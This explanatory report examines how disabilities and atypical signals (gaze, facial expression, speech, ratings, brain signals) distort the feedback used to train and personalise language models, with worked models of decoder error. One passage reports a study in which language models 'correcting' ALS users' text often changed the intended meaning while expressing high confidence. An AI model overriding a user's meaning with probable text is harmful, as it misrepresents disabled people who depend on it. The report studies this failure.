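The predicted gaze is also based on a narrow group of readers. Both gaze-prediction models learned partly from the ZuCo recordings, which came from groups of 12 and 18 healthy adults, all native English speakers, according to *Reading Task Classification Using EEG and Eye-Tracking Data* (2021). *ZuCo 2.0* (2019) reports that the second group originally had 19 people, but the researchers excluded one because of trouble calibrating the eye tracker. The models also learned from other datasets, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge that the training data was small and entirely in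 English. This matters because language models predict reading times better for some cognitive groups than for others, according to evidence cited in *EMTeC* (2024).

Later work with real gaze has not drawn on a much wider group. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) recorded 24 people as they compared answers from language models. All had at least a Master's degree, strong English and normal or corrected vision, and none had a history of neurological illness. When several people read the same text, the researchers averaged their measurements to even out individual differences. That makes sense for studying how people read in general, but a personalised system would need those differences.

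Readers perceive letters around the point they are looking at, so the newest gaze reward model, in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), spreads attention over the nearby text, most strongly at the centre. It predicts preferences more accurately than a baseline model. But the right amount of spread may differ between readers. Some researchers think people with dyslexia process fewer letters at a glance, and *Eye Movements of French Dyslexic Adults While Reading Texts* found that dyslexic students made extra fixations, which fits that idea.

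### Dyslexia and reading time

Dyslexia affects roughly 3–6% of schoolchildren. *Visual and Oculomotor Function in Developmental Dyslexia* (Martinez-Perez, Oliveira and Baltazar, 2026) combined 26 studies and found that dyslexic readers' eyes stop on the text more often and for longer, go back more, and move forward in smaller steps. In *Dyslexics' Fragile Oculomotor Control Is Further Destabilized by Increased Text Difficulty*, dyslexic teenagers read a hard text at 92 words a minute, compared with 136 for other teenagers, and 35% of their eye movements went backwards, compared with 28%.

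Chang and colleagues chose their features on the assumption that people spend longer on answers they like. A reader who is slow at everything needn't be a problem, because comparing two answers can cancel out the person's usual speed. But the comparison can mislead when one answer is harder to read. Suppose a dyslexic user compares a plain answer with one full of long, rare words. They may spend twice as long on the second because they are struggling with it, and the system may count the extra time as a preference. If it then produces more answers in that style, it makes reading harder for that user.

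The teenagers' results support this concern, because on an easier text the two groups no longer differed significantly in how often their eyes went back. The gaze pattern therefore depends on the text as well as the reader. It also isn't unique to dyslexia. In *Parafoveal Processing and Transposed‐Letter Effects in Developmental Dyslexic Reading*, dyslexic children's first look at a word lasted 322 milliseconds on average, longer than the 252 for children of the same age but close to the 312 for younger children at the same reading level. Adults with low literacy or a weak grasp of the language might therefore produce similar traces.

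### When the tracker can't find the gaze

An eye tracker also needs calibration, during which the user looks at a series of dots while the software works out how the image of the eye relates to each position. People with nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes, can't hold their gaze on a dot, so the standard procedure fails for many of them. *A robust method for calibration of eye tracking data recorded during nystagmus* proposes one that works despite the movement. In *Eye movements elevate crowding in idiopathic infantile nystagmus syndrome*, researchers first calibrated the tracker on a person with typical vision, then refined the calibration while each participant looked at five positions for five seconds each.

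Some eye-tracking data can be unusable even after a successful calibration. In people with mild nystagmus, a tracker can show where they are looking but not reliably for how long, according to *Method for assessing visual saliency in children with cerebral/cortical visual impairment*. Gaze rewards rely heavily on how long people look, so they would lose some of their most important information.

Strabismus, in which the two eyes point in different directions, causes similar trouble. *Gaze, visual, myoelectric, and inertial data of grasps for intelligent prosthetics* reports that researchers couldn't calibrate the eye tracker for a participant with strabismus, and that about half of that person's gaze samples were invalid. Drooping eyelids probably interfere too, because they can cover part of the pupil. *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* reports that narrow eyes, small pupils and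 downward-pointing lashes make tracking less accurate, and that glasses make it less precise.

These problems affect a sizeable share of some groups:

- Researchers could calibrate a tracker for 84.6% of children with cerebral palsy, as *Assessment of Gaze Fixations and Shifts in Children with Cerebral Palsy* reports. In other studies, the rate for typically developing children was 92–100%.
- In *The Feasibility of Using Virtual Reality and Eye Tracking in Research*, 23% of 70 older adults gave no usable gaze data, and another 17% gave only some. Trifocal glasses, cataracts and irregular pupils were common causes.

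A failed calibration doesn't mean that someone can't pay attention. Among the older adults, calibration worked for 92% of those with Alzheimer's disease but only 68% of those without it, so glasses and eye conditions seem to have mattered more than cognitive decline. Among the children with cerebral palsy, success was unrelated to how limited their movement was. Special calibration methods can work for some users who would otherwise fail, but they work best with an examiner present, and a chatbot that tracks gaze through a webcam won't have one.

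### Faces

Expression software detects which facial muscles move and how far, then matches the combination to a label such as "happy" or "angry". *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) gives a language-model tutor this kind of information about the student's expression, along with the student's words. The software does well on typical faces in standard photographs. *Overconfident, but angry at least* cites a test in which FaceReader, a popular commercial program, labelled 88% of expressions correctly, compared with 85% for human judges.

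Facial palsy, a weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles, can make such software barely more accurate than guessing. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* tested a program on 45 patients and six emotions. The program labelled 23.89% of their expressions correctly, when guessing would give about 17%. After training on faces with palsy, it labelled 66.58% correctly. The patients' signals were therefore largely atypical rather than weak. Even after this training, accuracy fell from 72% for mild palsy to 62% for severe palsy.

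FaceReader can also miss a change that matters to the patient. In *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, Müller, Zeier and colleagues (2025) treated 11 people with botulinum toxin, which relaxes overactive muscles. The patients reported better social well-being and their faces became more symmetrical, but their FaceReader emotion scores didn't change significantly. Müller and colleagues suggest this is because the treatment reduced the muscle activity that FaceReader measures.

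People tend to see negative emotion in a face with palsy even when the person is smiling, according to *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis*. Software that learns from human labels could pick up the same bias and repeatedly classify a satisfied user as dissatisfied. For the 20–30% of patients who never fully recover, this problem would not be temporary.

Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement. A review, *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*, reports reduced expression in up to 92% of patients. In *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson's disease*, clinicians saw it in 45% of newly diagnosed patients, and video analysis detected it in 57%. In *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease*, 15 human observers watched videos of posed emotions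 and correctly identified fewer of those posed by either group of patients than by healthy people.

Software can detect the effects of Parkinson's disease on a face without being able to read the person's emotions. *Changes in facial expressions can distinguish Parkinson's disease via Bayesian inference* (Mouse, Gong and colleagues, 2025) used FaceReader's output to help distinguish 18 patients from 18 people without the disease. The result is promising for diagnosis, but it also means that the output partly reflects Parkinson's, which is a problem when it is used as feedback. A system that treats a still face as a sign of boredom would wrongly classify many people with Parkinson's as bored.

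Autistic people's expressions are harder to recognise on average, and experiments have found that autistic observers have this difficulty too. The expressions vary from person to person, so training a system on a group of autistic people may help less than training it on the individual.

Facial feedback may be unreliable for everybody. In *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that facial movements are poor evidence of what anyone feels. People scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. If they are right, FaceReader's 88% score is less useful than it looks, because it measures how well the program recognises the expression a photograph is supposed to show, which may not match what the person felt.

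A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for feedback. Suppose users dislike 20% of a chatbot's answers, scowl at 30% of those, and also scowl at 10% of the answers they like. In 100 answers, they would scowl at six they disliked and eight they liked. Even with perfect scowl detection, most scowls would be false alarms, and the system would miss 14 of the 20 disliked answers. Using context and calibrating to each person might improve these results, but the objection seems strong enough that a system shouldn't rely on a face alone to judge whether a user liked an answer.

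### Clicks and typed ratings

A thumbs-down is easy to interpret, but Chang and colleagues cite a response rate of only 1–3%. At that rate, a chatbot with a million users would get ratings from 10,000 to 30,000 of them. That is plenty of data, but it comes only from users who chose to respond, and collecting more ratings the same way won't correct for the absence of those who didn't.

Disabled users may be especially likely to leave answers unrated. The rating buttons are often small icons next to each other, which are hard to hit with a tremor, and a slip can turn approval into disapproval. Someone who uses a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, may have to step through many controls to reach the buttons. If the developer hasn't labelled them, the screen reader may announce only "button". If disabled users made up 5% of all users and rated answers half as often as everyone else, they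 would supply only 2.6% of the ratings, and some of those could be slips.

Typed comments carry more detail than clicks but require more of the user. People who have low literacy or are writing in a second language may leave a short comment or none. A short comment such as "bad answer" could mean that the facts were wrong or that the sentences were too difficult. There are far fewer good figures on how often this happens than on speech recognition.

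Mouse movements also leave people out. They contributed more than gaze to Chang and colleagues' reward model, partly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer. But many blind people navigate entirely by keyboard and produce no mouse data, and a tremor adds movements unrelated to the answer.

### People whose feedback nobody collects

Some people could give readable feedback, but developers ask someone else. Image descriptions, for example, are particularly important to blind people, but sighted raters often judge them because they can compare the description with the picture. This comparison is good for catching errors but poor for finding out which details are useful to someone who can't see the picture. In a 2022 study, blind and low-vision participants placed great value on whether a description suited the page where the picture appeared, which the automatic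 scores of the time did not measure. A description of a photographed coat should give its cut and colour on a shopping site, but name the person wearing it in a news story.

Replacing the sighted raters with blind ones would create a different problem, because a blind user can be satisfied with a false description. Research published in 2017 found that blind Twitter users tended to trust automatic captions, and even to invent explanations for captions that didn't fit the rest of the post. The sensible solution is to ask sighted people whether a description is accurate and blind people whether it is useful.

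Developers also discard some of the feedback they collect. When OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it chose them partly by how well their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. Developers have good reason to screen out careless raters, who add noise, but agreement can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with different needs. Asking the same question twice would be a fairer test, since careful raters should give the same answer both times, even if they disagree with the researchers.

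Majority voting has a similar effect even if nobody is removed. Suppose one rater in ten needs a different kind of answer from the rest. If three randomly chosen raters vote on each pair, that minority will win only 2.8% of the votes. The data used to train a reward model would then contain almost no sign of this minority.

Quality checks that don't measure agreement can also exclude people. Chang and colleagues required gaze-tracking accuracy of at least 70% and admitted crowd workers with 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% acceptance rate. They then flagged 39 of their 83 workers for looking at too little of the text or too often outside it, and removed the 24 of them whose written summaries were also weak. Most of those 24 may well have been careless, but someone with strabismus can appear to be looking away from the text, and a person working in a second language can write a weak summary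 after reading every word.

### Comparing the channels

The same person can have trouble with several channels. Parkinson's disease can make the voice quiet, the face still and the hands shaky, while ALS can eventually take away speech, typing and facial movement. So a developer can't assume that a second channel will work for the people the first one misses, even though results for different brain-computer interfaces might suggest it.

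The figures in the table measure different things, so they can't rank the channels.

| Channel | Cause of failure | People affected | Best current figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Imprecise articulation | People with severe dysarthria | 52% of words wrong, against 1% in mild cases |
| Speech | Repetitions and broken-off words | People who stutter | 14% of intended words wrong |
| Speech | Too few similar speakers in the training data | People with Parkinson's, ALS and other conditions | 8% of words wrong after adaptation; 18% for an unadapted recogniser |
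| Gaze | The tracker can't calibrate or loses the eye | Older adults; people with nystagmus, strabismus or cerebral palsy | No usable data from 23% of older adults in one study |
| Gaze | Effort looks like interest | Dyslexic readers, and probably people reading in a second language | Reading speed of 92 words a minute against 136; effect on learned preferences unknown |
| Face | Muscles move in an unusual pattern | People with facial palsy | 67% of expressions correct after training on similar faces, 24% before |
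| Face | Muscles move too little | People with Parkinson's | Reduced expression in up to 92%; effect on learned preferences unknown |
| Clicks and ratings | Most users never respond | Nearly everyone, probably disabled users most | 1–3% of users give ratings |
| Any channel | Developers ask other people or discard the answers | Blind users; raters who disagree with the majority | No reliable overall figure |

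## What does a system learn about a person whose signal is weak or atypical?

A system learns slowly from a weak signal, underestimates how much the person cares, and falls back on what other people like. If the signal is atypical, the system can learn the opposite of what the person wants and become more certain of it with every reading. A simple model shows roughly how large these effects are. Suppose the decoder reads Mara with accuracy q = 0.8 and Jonas with q = 0.6, and that its errors are random, independent, and equally common for satisfied and dissatisfied judgements. Both accuracies are illustrative, though 0.8 is close to the average in Zhang and colleagues' picture study.

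### How many readings does one judgement take?

With two equally likely answers, the earlier formula for the information in a BCI user's choice reduces to

I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Mara's readings carry 0.28 bits each and Jonas's carry 0.03. Jonas's accuracy is three-quarters of Mara's, but each of his readings carries only about a tenth as much information, because an accuracy of 0.6 is so close to guessing.

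Suppose the system takes several readings of the same judgement and goes with the majority. To be right at least 95% of the time, it needs seven readings from Mara, since five give 94.2% and seven give 96.7%. It needs 67 from Jonas, since 65 fall just short. Kim and colleagues' robot arm could easily collect that many, but Jonas would mostly be bored by the time he had seen the same picture 67 times.

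### Preferences that look weaker than they are

In the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the two scores and β is set to 1. If a decoder then misreads some of the choices, the system records a with probability

P(recorded a) = qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)(1 − σ(Δ)) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)σ(Δ)

The factor 2q − 1 determines how much a real preference changes what the system records. It is 1 for a perfect decoder, 0.6 for Mara and 0.2 for Jonas. The usual measure of how precisely a comparison can estimate Δ is the Fisher information. For a person who is nearly indifferent, it is (2q − 1)²/4 per comparison, which is 0.25 with a perfect decoder, 0.09 for Mara and 0.01 for Jonas. So Jonas has to make nine times as many comparisons as Mara before the system can estimate his preference equally well. The ratio grows with stronger preferences,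 reaching about eleven at Δ = 2.

These figures assume that the system knows how often it misreads each person. A system that ignores the misreadings will also get the strength of the preference wrong, however much data it collects:

| True gap between the scores | Gap the system infers for Mara | Gap the system infers for Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
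| Extremely large | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The system can't learn a score gap larger than 0.41 between two of Jonas's answers, because it records his choice correctly only 60% of the time, even when he detests the other answer. An answer he finds offensive ends up with almost the same score as one he finds slightly wordy.

This does no harm if the system only has to identify which of two answers Jonas likes better, since the inferred gap always has the right sign. It matters when his preference competes with something else. RLHF, for example, usually penalizes moving too far from the original model, and a preference that looks mild is less likely to outweigh that penalty. The same happens when a system weighs Jonas's wishes against cost, speed or what another user wants.

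### Falling back on the average

A system that has little data on a person should rely partly on what it knows about people in general. The standard way to do this is

estimate = w × (estimate from the person's own data) + (1 − w) × (population average)

with w = nI/(nI + 1/v). Here n is the number of comparisons, I is now the Fisher information in each one, and v is the variance of the preference across the population. With v = 1 and 20 comparisons, w is 0.83 for a perfectly read person, 0.64 for Mara and 0.17 for Jonas. Jonas therefore gets five parts of the population average to one part of his own opinion. He would need 180 comparisons to get the weight that Mara gets after 20.

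This kind of shrinkage makes the system's estimates more accurate on average. An estimate of Jonas's preference from his data alone would have a variance of 5, while people's real preferences have a variance of only 1. Ignoring his readings would therefore be more accurate, on average, than taking them at face value, and combining them with the population average is more accurate than either.

But a result that is good on average can still be bad for someone with unusual tastes. Suppose most people like long answers and the population average is 1 point in their favour, while Mara and Jonas both favour short answers by 1 point. They are each 2 points from the average. The system moves Mara's estimate 64% of the way from the average to her real preference, to about 0.3 in favour of short answers. It moves Jonas's only 17% of the way, to about 0.7 in favour of long ones. So although they want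 the same thing and have answered the same number of questions, Mara will typically get short answers and Jonas long ones.

How much Jonas loses depends on how much people's tastes differ. Personalisation doesn't always help, even when feedback is easy to read. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) notes that some studies found a benefit, while others found that models without personalisation often did as well or better. Where that is true, Jonas loses little by getting a model fitted to average preferences.

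The people whose signals are hardest to read may also have needs furthest from the average. Dyslexia can distort a gaze signal and also make someone want plainer text. A person who can only answer by brain signal may want yes-or-no questions. The system relies most on the average for these people, although the average is a poor guide to what they need.

### When a minority outvotes the majority

Pooling many people's feedback removes most of the random error, but it can still give the wrong result if the decoder reads one group better than another. Suppose 45 people prefer answer A and the decoder reads them with an accuracy of 0.9. Another 55 people prefer B, and the decoder reads them with an accuracy of 0.6. The expected number of votes for A is

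45 × 0.9 + 55 × 0.4 = 62.5

A wins by 62.5 votes to 37.5 even though the majority wanted B, because 22 of A's votes came from people who wanted B. Asking the same 100 people repeatedly would only make the wrong result look more certain.

The majority preference lost because each person's vote has an effective weight of 2q − 1, so the 45 people who prefer A count as 36 and the 55 who prefer B count as 11. At these accuracies, the harder-to-read group would need to make up more than 80% of the population to win.

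The result reverses only if the decoder is less accurate for one group than the other and the two groups want different things. If it read everybody with an accuracy of 0.6, B would win by 51 votes to 49. Poor accuracy alone, or unequal accuracy unrelated to people's tastes, only narrows the margin.

### Users who give up

A poor result can also reduce the feedback that would have corrected it. Once the system has settled on A, the people who wanted B have less reason to keep responding. Giving feedback takes as much effort as before and doesn't seem to change anything, and some of them will stop using the system altogether.

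Suppose a tenth of the remaining B group stops giving feedback each month, while everyone in the A group continues. After a year, about 16 of the 55 are left, and A's share of the decoded votes has risen from 62.5% to 77%, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the system counts silence as approval, it will record the 39 or so people who gave up as satisfied users of A, which makes the error larger.

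During that year, the developer would see average reading accuracy among people still giving feedback rise from 73.5% to 82%, because the people who left were the ones the decoder read badly. The dropout rate is made up, and real users might instead complain louder or switch to typing. But a developer who looks only at active users can't tell this loss of users from an improvement in the decoder.

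### When the signal is atypical

Now suppose that Jonas's signal is atypical instead of weak, and that the decoder reads it correctly 30% of the time. Because the decoder is wrong more often than right, adding readings to a majority vote makes the verdict less accurate. A majority of seven readings is correct 13% of the time, and a majority of 21 is correct 3% of the time.

The system's confidence grows as well. Suppose it assumes an accuracy of 0.8 for everyone, and Jonas keeps reacting to a style of picture he dislikes. Out of ten readings, about seven come out as "satisfied" and three as "not satisfied". Each extra "satisfied" multiplies the odds that he likes the style by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so from even odds they rise to 4⁴, or 256 to 1. After 20 readings, they are 65,536 to 1. Shrinkage towards the population average would keep a weakly read person's estimate closer to that average, but it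 gives little protection here because the system overestimates how accurately it reads Jonas.

Yet an accuracy of 0.3 is as informative as an accuracy of 0.7, because the decoder's verdicts can be reversed. Both carry 0.12 bits per reading, about four times as much as a weak signal read at 0.6. To detect that its verdicts on Jonas should be reversed, the system needs some cases labelled with what he really thought. If it compares its verdicts with 15 such labels and reverses them when most disagree, it will make the right choice about 95% of the time. It can then read him with an accuracy of 0.7. The same number of labelled cases would help very little with a person whose signal is truly weak, because there is no consistent error to correct.

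Reversing the verdict is the simplest correction, but it doesn't always work. In the earlier example of two electrodes, the decoder classified everything Jonas felt as satisfaction. Reversing that would classify everything as dissatisfaction, which is just as useless. The voltages clearly distinguish his two reactions, but the verdict is the same for both. To correct this, the decoder has to learn which differences in the recorded voltages separate his reactions, and a system that stores only verdicts no longer has those recordings.

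### Where the simple model breaks down

Real decoders often make one kind of error more than the other. Suppose a decoder recognises 90% of Jonas's approvals but only 40% of his complaints. If the two are equally common, its accuracy is 65%, higher than in the weak case above. But it misreads 60% of his complaints as approvals, so when he dislikes something, a majority vote over many readings will almost certainly give the wrong answer. A single value of q doesn't show that his approvals behave like a strong signal while his complaints behave like an atypical one.

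Complaints appear in 40% of readings when he dislikes something and in only 10% when he likes it. A system that knew both rates could still work out what he thought from a few dozen readings. A majority vote is the wrong rule for him because it requires complaints in more than 50% of readings.

Errors also tend to repeat themselves. A loose electrode can spoil a whole session, and a recogniser that can't understand Jonas's "no" will probably fail on his next one too. If ρ is the correlation between any two readings, n readings are worth roughly

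n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Even with a modest correlation of 0.1, Jonas's 67 readings are worth about nine, and no number of readings is worth more than ten. Nine independent readings at q = 0.6 give the right majority only 73% of the time. So the earlier figure of 67 is optimistic, and in a case like this more data from the same session would never get him to 95%.

The model may underestimate what the system can learn from Jonas, because it treats all his readings as equally doubtful when some may be much clearer than others. If the decoder reads one reaction in five with certainty and picks at random for the rest, its overall accuracy is still 0.6. But if it can identify the clear readings, the information averages 0.2 bits per reading instead of 0.03. Strong reactions may well be the clear ones, in which case the system would at least catch the complaints that matter most to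 him.

A decoder needs a trustworthy measure of its own confidence to gain this benefit. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* reports that the confidence scores of current systems for turning brain activity into text do not reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

### One noise setting for everyone

Research on personalisation usually relies on choices people make by clicking, and it often assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) study a chatbot that can tutor in six styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. Students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the chatbot shows two answers in different styles, and the student picks one. The method uses earlier students' choices to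 form an expectation about the next student's preferences.

The choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, where β is "a known parameter controlling feedback noise, shared across users and rounds". On new students and topics, the method removed 44–48% of the avoidable loss from picking styles at random, which is a good result for so little data per person. But language models played the students, and the system always received their choices exactly as they made them.

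A decoder would break the assumption. When someone is nearly indifferent, misreading their choices has the same effect as multiplying β by 2q − 1, so Mara's β would fall to 60% of its assumed value and Jonas's to 20%. The system would attribute the difference to Jonas not caring much about teaching styles. His session would then help set the system's starting expectations for later students, and those expectations would barely reflect his tastes, even for a student who shared them.

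The shared setting also makes the system overconfident. Suppose that, for the 20 comparisons from before, the system is set to assume that it reads Jonas perfectly. It takes his preference to be a fifth of its real strength, but it also gives his data a weight of 0.83 instead of 0.17, which is five times too much. With these particular numbers the two errors cancel, and its estimate is the same as that of a system that uses his true accuracy. However, it calculates a remaining variance of 0.17 instead of 0.83, so it might well stop asking Jonas questions when there is good reason to ask more.

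Kang's theory has a related gap, because it represents each person by a set of weights on qualities an answer might have, with no separate term for how noisy that person's feedback is. Kang proves that personalisation can be very efficient if users are diverse enough that, between them, they care about every quality that could change which answer is best.

Kang doesn't consider decoders, but the theory suggests that one would understate the tastes of people it reads poorly. Noisy readings make all of a person's weights look smaller, and the measure of diversity uses the squares of the weights, so Jonas's tastes would contribute about 4% of what they would if the system read him perfectly. If some quality matters only to people whose signals are hard to read, such as whether an answer works well when a screen reader speaks it aloud, the system may barely detect that anyone wants it.

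### When a language model finishes the sentence

Many interfaces that turn brain activity into text combine the decoder's reading with a language model's estimate of what people usually write, and that estimate can override what the user means. Suppose a carer asks whether the user is comfortable, the language model gives "yes" a 90% probability, and the user means "no". Each reading of "no" multiplies the odds of "no" by q/(1 − q), which is 4 for Mara and 1.5 for Jonas. For "no" to become the more likely answer, Mara's "no" readings have to outnumber her "yes" readings by two, which takes about three readings on average. Jonas's have to outnumber his by six, which takes about 30.

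This reliance on expectations has a benefit. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) used magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of a person listening to speech. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They assembled short sentences of the kind a patient might need, using a 92-word vocabulary, and tried to recover them using five recordings of each word. The brain decoder alone got 74.3% of the words wrong, and the language model alone got 73.8% wrong. Together they got 36.6% wrong, so each supplied information that the other lacked.

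Two other results from this experiment match the simple model. When the researchers combined more recordings per word, the best weight for the language model was lower, as shrinkage predicts. And when they replaced the brain recordings with noise, the combined system got 97.1% of the words wrong, far worse than the language model alone, probably because it still weighted the noise as if it were a real recording. Someone with a very weak signal could be in the same position, and would then be better off if the system ignored their brain activity.

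Sensible-looking output doesn't prove that a system has read the person. Jayalath and Parker Jones also re-examined an influential earlier decoder that predicted all the words in a sentence together. It identified 22.3% of words from real recordings and 22.0% from artificial signals that contained no brain activity. The overlapping stretches of recording revealed how long each word lasted, which was enough to narrow down the possible words. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) concludes more generally that a plausible result can't establish what part the brain signal played in producing it.

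Errors that remain after adding context can also look more convincing. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, had a system identify which of 1,464 audio clips a person was listening to. Using context from earlier in the recording raised its accuracy from 44% to 59%. In one case that the system still got wrong, context moved the right clip from 40th place to seventh, but it also raised the odds of the top-ranked wrong clip over the runner-up from nearly even to about 34 to 1.

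A bigger final lead was a good sign that the context had corrected the error when the right clip started in second or third place, but it meant a correction was less likely when the clip started between 21st and 50th. In 46.6% of the remaining errors, the right clip had started below 20th. Confidence was therefore most misleading where the brain signal had given the right answer least support, which is a problem for people with weak signals.

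Important messages are often improbable. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) singles out names, negation and unusual expressions as cases where an interface has to preserve an unlikely choice. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that language models can shift the output towards probable text and away from what the person meant.

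Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026) summarises a large simulation from August 2026 in which Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues measured this effect. They took the kind of phrases that people with ALS record for later use, added typing errors like those a brain-controlled speller might make, and asked 20 language models to correct them. The models changed the meaning 2.2% of the time when the text had no errors, and 60.3% of the time when 40% of the characters were wrong. Once 20–30% of the characters were wrong, the models produced fluent text with the wrong meaning more often than they recovered the intended phrase.

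The models' stated confidence was a poor safeguard, because 28.4% of the corrections they gave with at least 90% confidence did not keep the original meaning. The exact rates are uncertain, since the AI judges of meaning agreed only moderately with people. The errors were also simulated rather than taken from brain signals, and real spellers make less random errors. But a rise from 2% to 60% is much too large for disagreement among judges to explain, and it affects the users whose signals are hardest to decode.

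The language model has much less to fill in when the signal is clear. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who has electrodes implanted in his brain. Over nearly two years he communicated 183,060 sentences and marked 92% of them as at least mostly correct.

Results from scalp electrodes can also be reassuring. Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) describes a companion study in which Gorenshtein and colleagues took 3,373 letter choices that 47 people with ALS had made on a P300 speller and decoded them again with various language models. On average, the language model accounted for only 8.6% of the change in the system's estimate of which letter the person wanted, and the brain signal accounted for the rest. In 4.4% of choices, combining the two produced the right letter when the brain signal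 alone would not have.

A P300 speller collects many flashes for each letter, so it is a favourable case. The median influence of the language model was 2.9%, about a third of the average, so its influence must have been far above average in some cases. If those cases came mainly from the people with the weakest signals, as the simple model predicts, the average over 47 people would greatly understate the language model's influence for them.

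## Can better learning methods make up for a weak or atypical signal?

Better learning methods can get more out of a weak signal, but they can't restore information that the signal never carried. Most of them do little for a person with an atypical signal, because they rely on the decoder's output being roughly right. Researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on simulated users, and apparently never on people whose signals a decoder systematically misreads.

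| Method | Weak signal | Atypical signal |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how well the system reads each person | Corrects the strength of the learned preferences | Can reveal a reversed signal, if the system knows some true answers |
| Borrowing from similar people | Reduces the number of answers needed | Can match the person with the wrong people |
| Choosing informative questions | Saves some questions, but fewer than for other users | Little help |
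| Giving more weight to the worst-off | Can make the system fit its own errors | Can make the person's results worse |
| Combining channels | Modest gain | Helps if another channel works or the system measures each channel's reliability |
| Asking when unsure | Prevents some mistakes but gives the person more work | Little help, because the system feels no need to ask |

### Measuring how well the system reads each person

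If a system had a measure of how accurately it reads Jonas, it could stop treating its own errors as signs that his preferences are mild. It can't estimate that accuracy from his choices alone, because they depend only on the product of β and the gap between two scores. A gap of 0.5 with β = 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 2 with β = 0.25.

One remedy is to have everybody answer the same question repeatedly. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows that if a person picks the worse of two options with probability P, then

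ln((1 − P)/P) = β × (gap between the two scores)

If Mara picks the worse option 12% of the time and Jonas 38%, the log-odds of picking the better option are 2.0 for her and 0.5 for him, so his β is a quarter of hers. In simulations, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25, on a scale where the largest β was 1, though the paper presents this as accurate. A bigger problem for personalisation is that the method assumes the gap in value between the two options is the same for everyone. If Jonas cares less about the difference, the method will treat him as noisy.

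Asking one person the same question twice avoids comparing people. If the person has a firm opinion and the decoder's errors are independent, two readings agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², where q is the decoder's accuracy. That is 68% for Mara and 52% for Jonas. But an accuracy of 0.3 produces the same 58% agreement as an accuracy of 0.7, so repetition can't reveal a reversed signal. If a decoder classified everything Jonas feels as satisfaction, its readings would always match, and it would appear perfectly accurate by this measure.

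Questions with known answers don't have this problem, and fewer are needed. Under the same assumptions, distinguishing an accuracy of 0.6 from one of 0.8 with 95% reliability takes about 55 questions with known answers, or about 100 questions asked twice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* obtains known answers by giving people a goal and asking them to give feedback as if it were their own. This should work for deliberate feedback, but people may not react spontaneously when a goal they don't care about isn't met. A picture with the wrong number of ice cubes might be a better test, since almost anyone who asked for seven and notices five will be dissatisfied.

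Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a related result for models that learn both an average score and a spread for each answer. Multiplying every score and spread by the same number changes no predicted comparison, so comparisons can't fix the scale. Two extra labels per answer, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is good, can fix it. Suppose an answer counts as acceptable when its score is above 0 and good when its score is above 1. If it is labeled acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time, its average score is 1 and its spread (the standard deviation) is 1. If it is labeled acceptable only 69% of the time and still good 50% of the time, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2.

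The method beat its competitors on four datasets of conflicting preferences, but the extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges. The spread also describes disagreement about an answer, not how hard it is to read one person. If a system asked Jonas for the two labels, his replies would pass through the same unreliable decoder.

A system that has measured Jonas's accuracy should probably use a fixed error probability, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions as an alternative, instead of just lowering his β. A low β still implies that his strongest preferences are read reliably, but a decoder may misread a strong preference as easily as a weak one. Neither correction makes his readings more informative, so he still needs at least nine times as many comparisons as Mara.

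### Borrowing from similar people

A system can reduce the number of comparisons a person has to make by using what it has learned from others. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, writes person i's reward as a weighted sum:

r_i = λ_i1 φ_1 + λ_i2 φ_2 + … + λ_iJ φ_J

Each φ is a shared base reward function that scores a quality such as conciseness or formality, and each λ is the weight a person gives that function. With 40 answers per user, using more than six functions brought little improvement, so the system can describe a person's preferences with about six numbers.

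With fewer than ten answers from each new user, PReF scored 10–15% higher on a standard measure of predictive accuracy than a single model for everybody. On one dataset, its responses beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five answers from the user and 80% after ten. Responses based on users' own written instructions about their preferences won 62% of the time. Language models supplied most of the preferences in these tests and judged the results.

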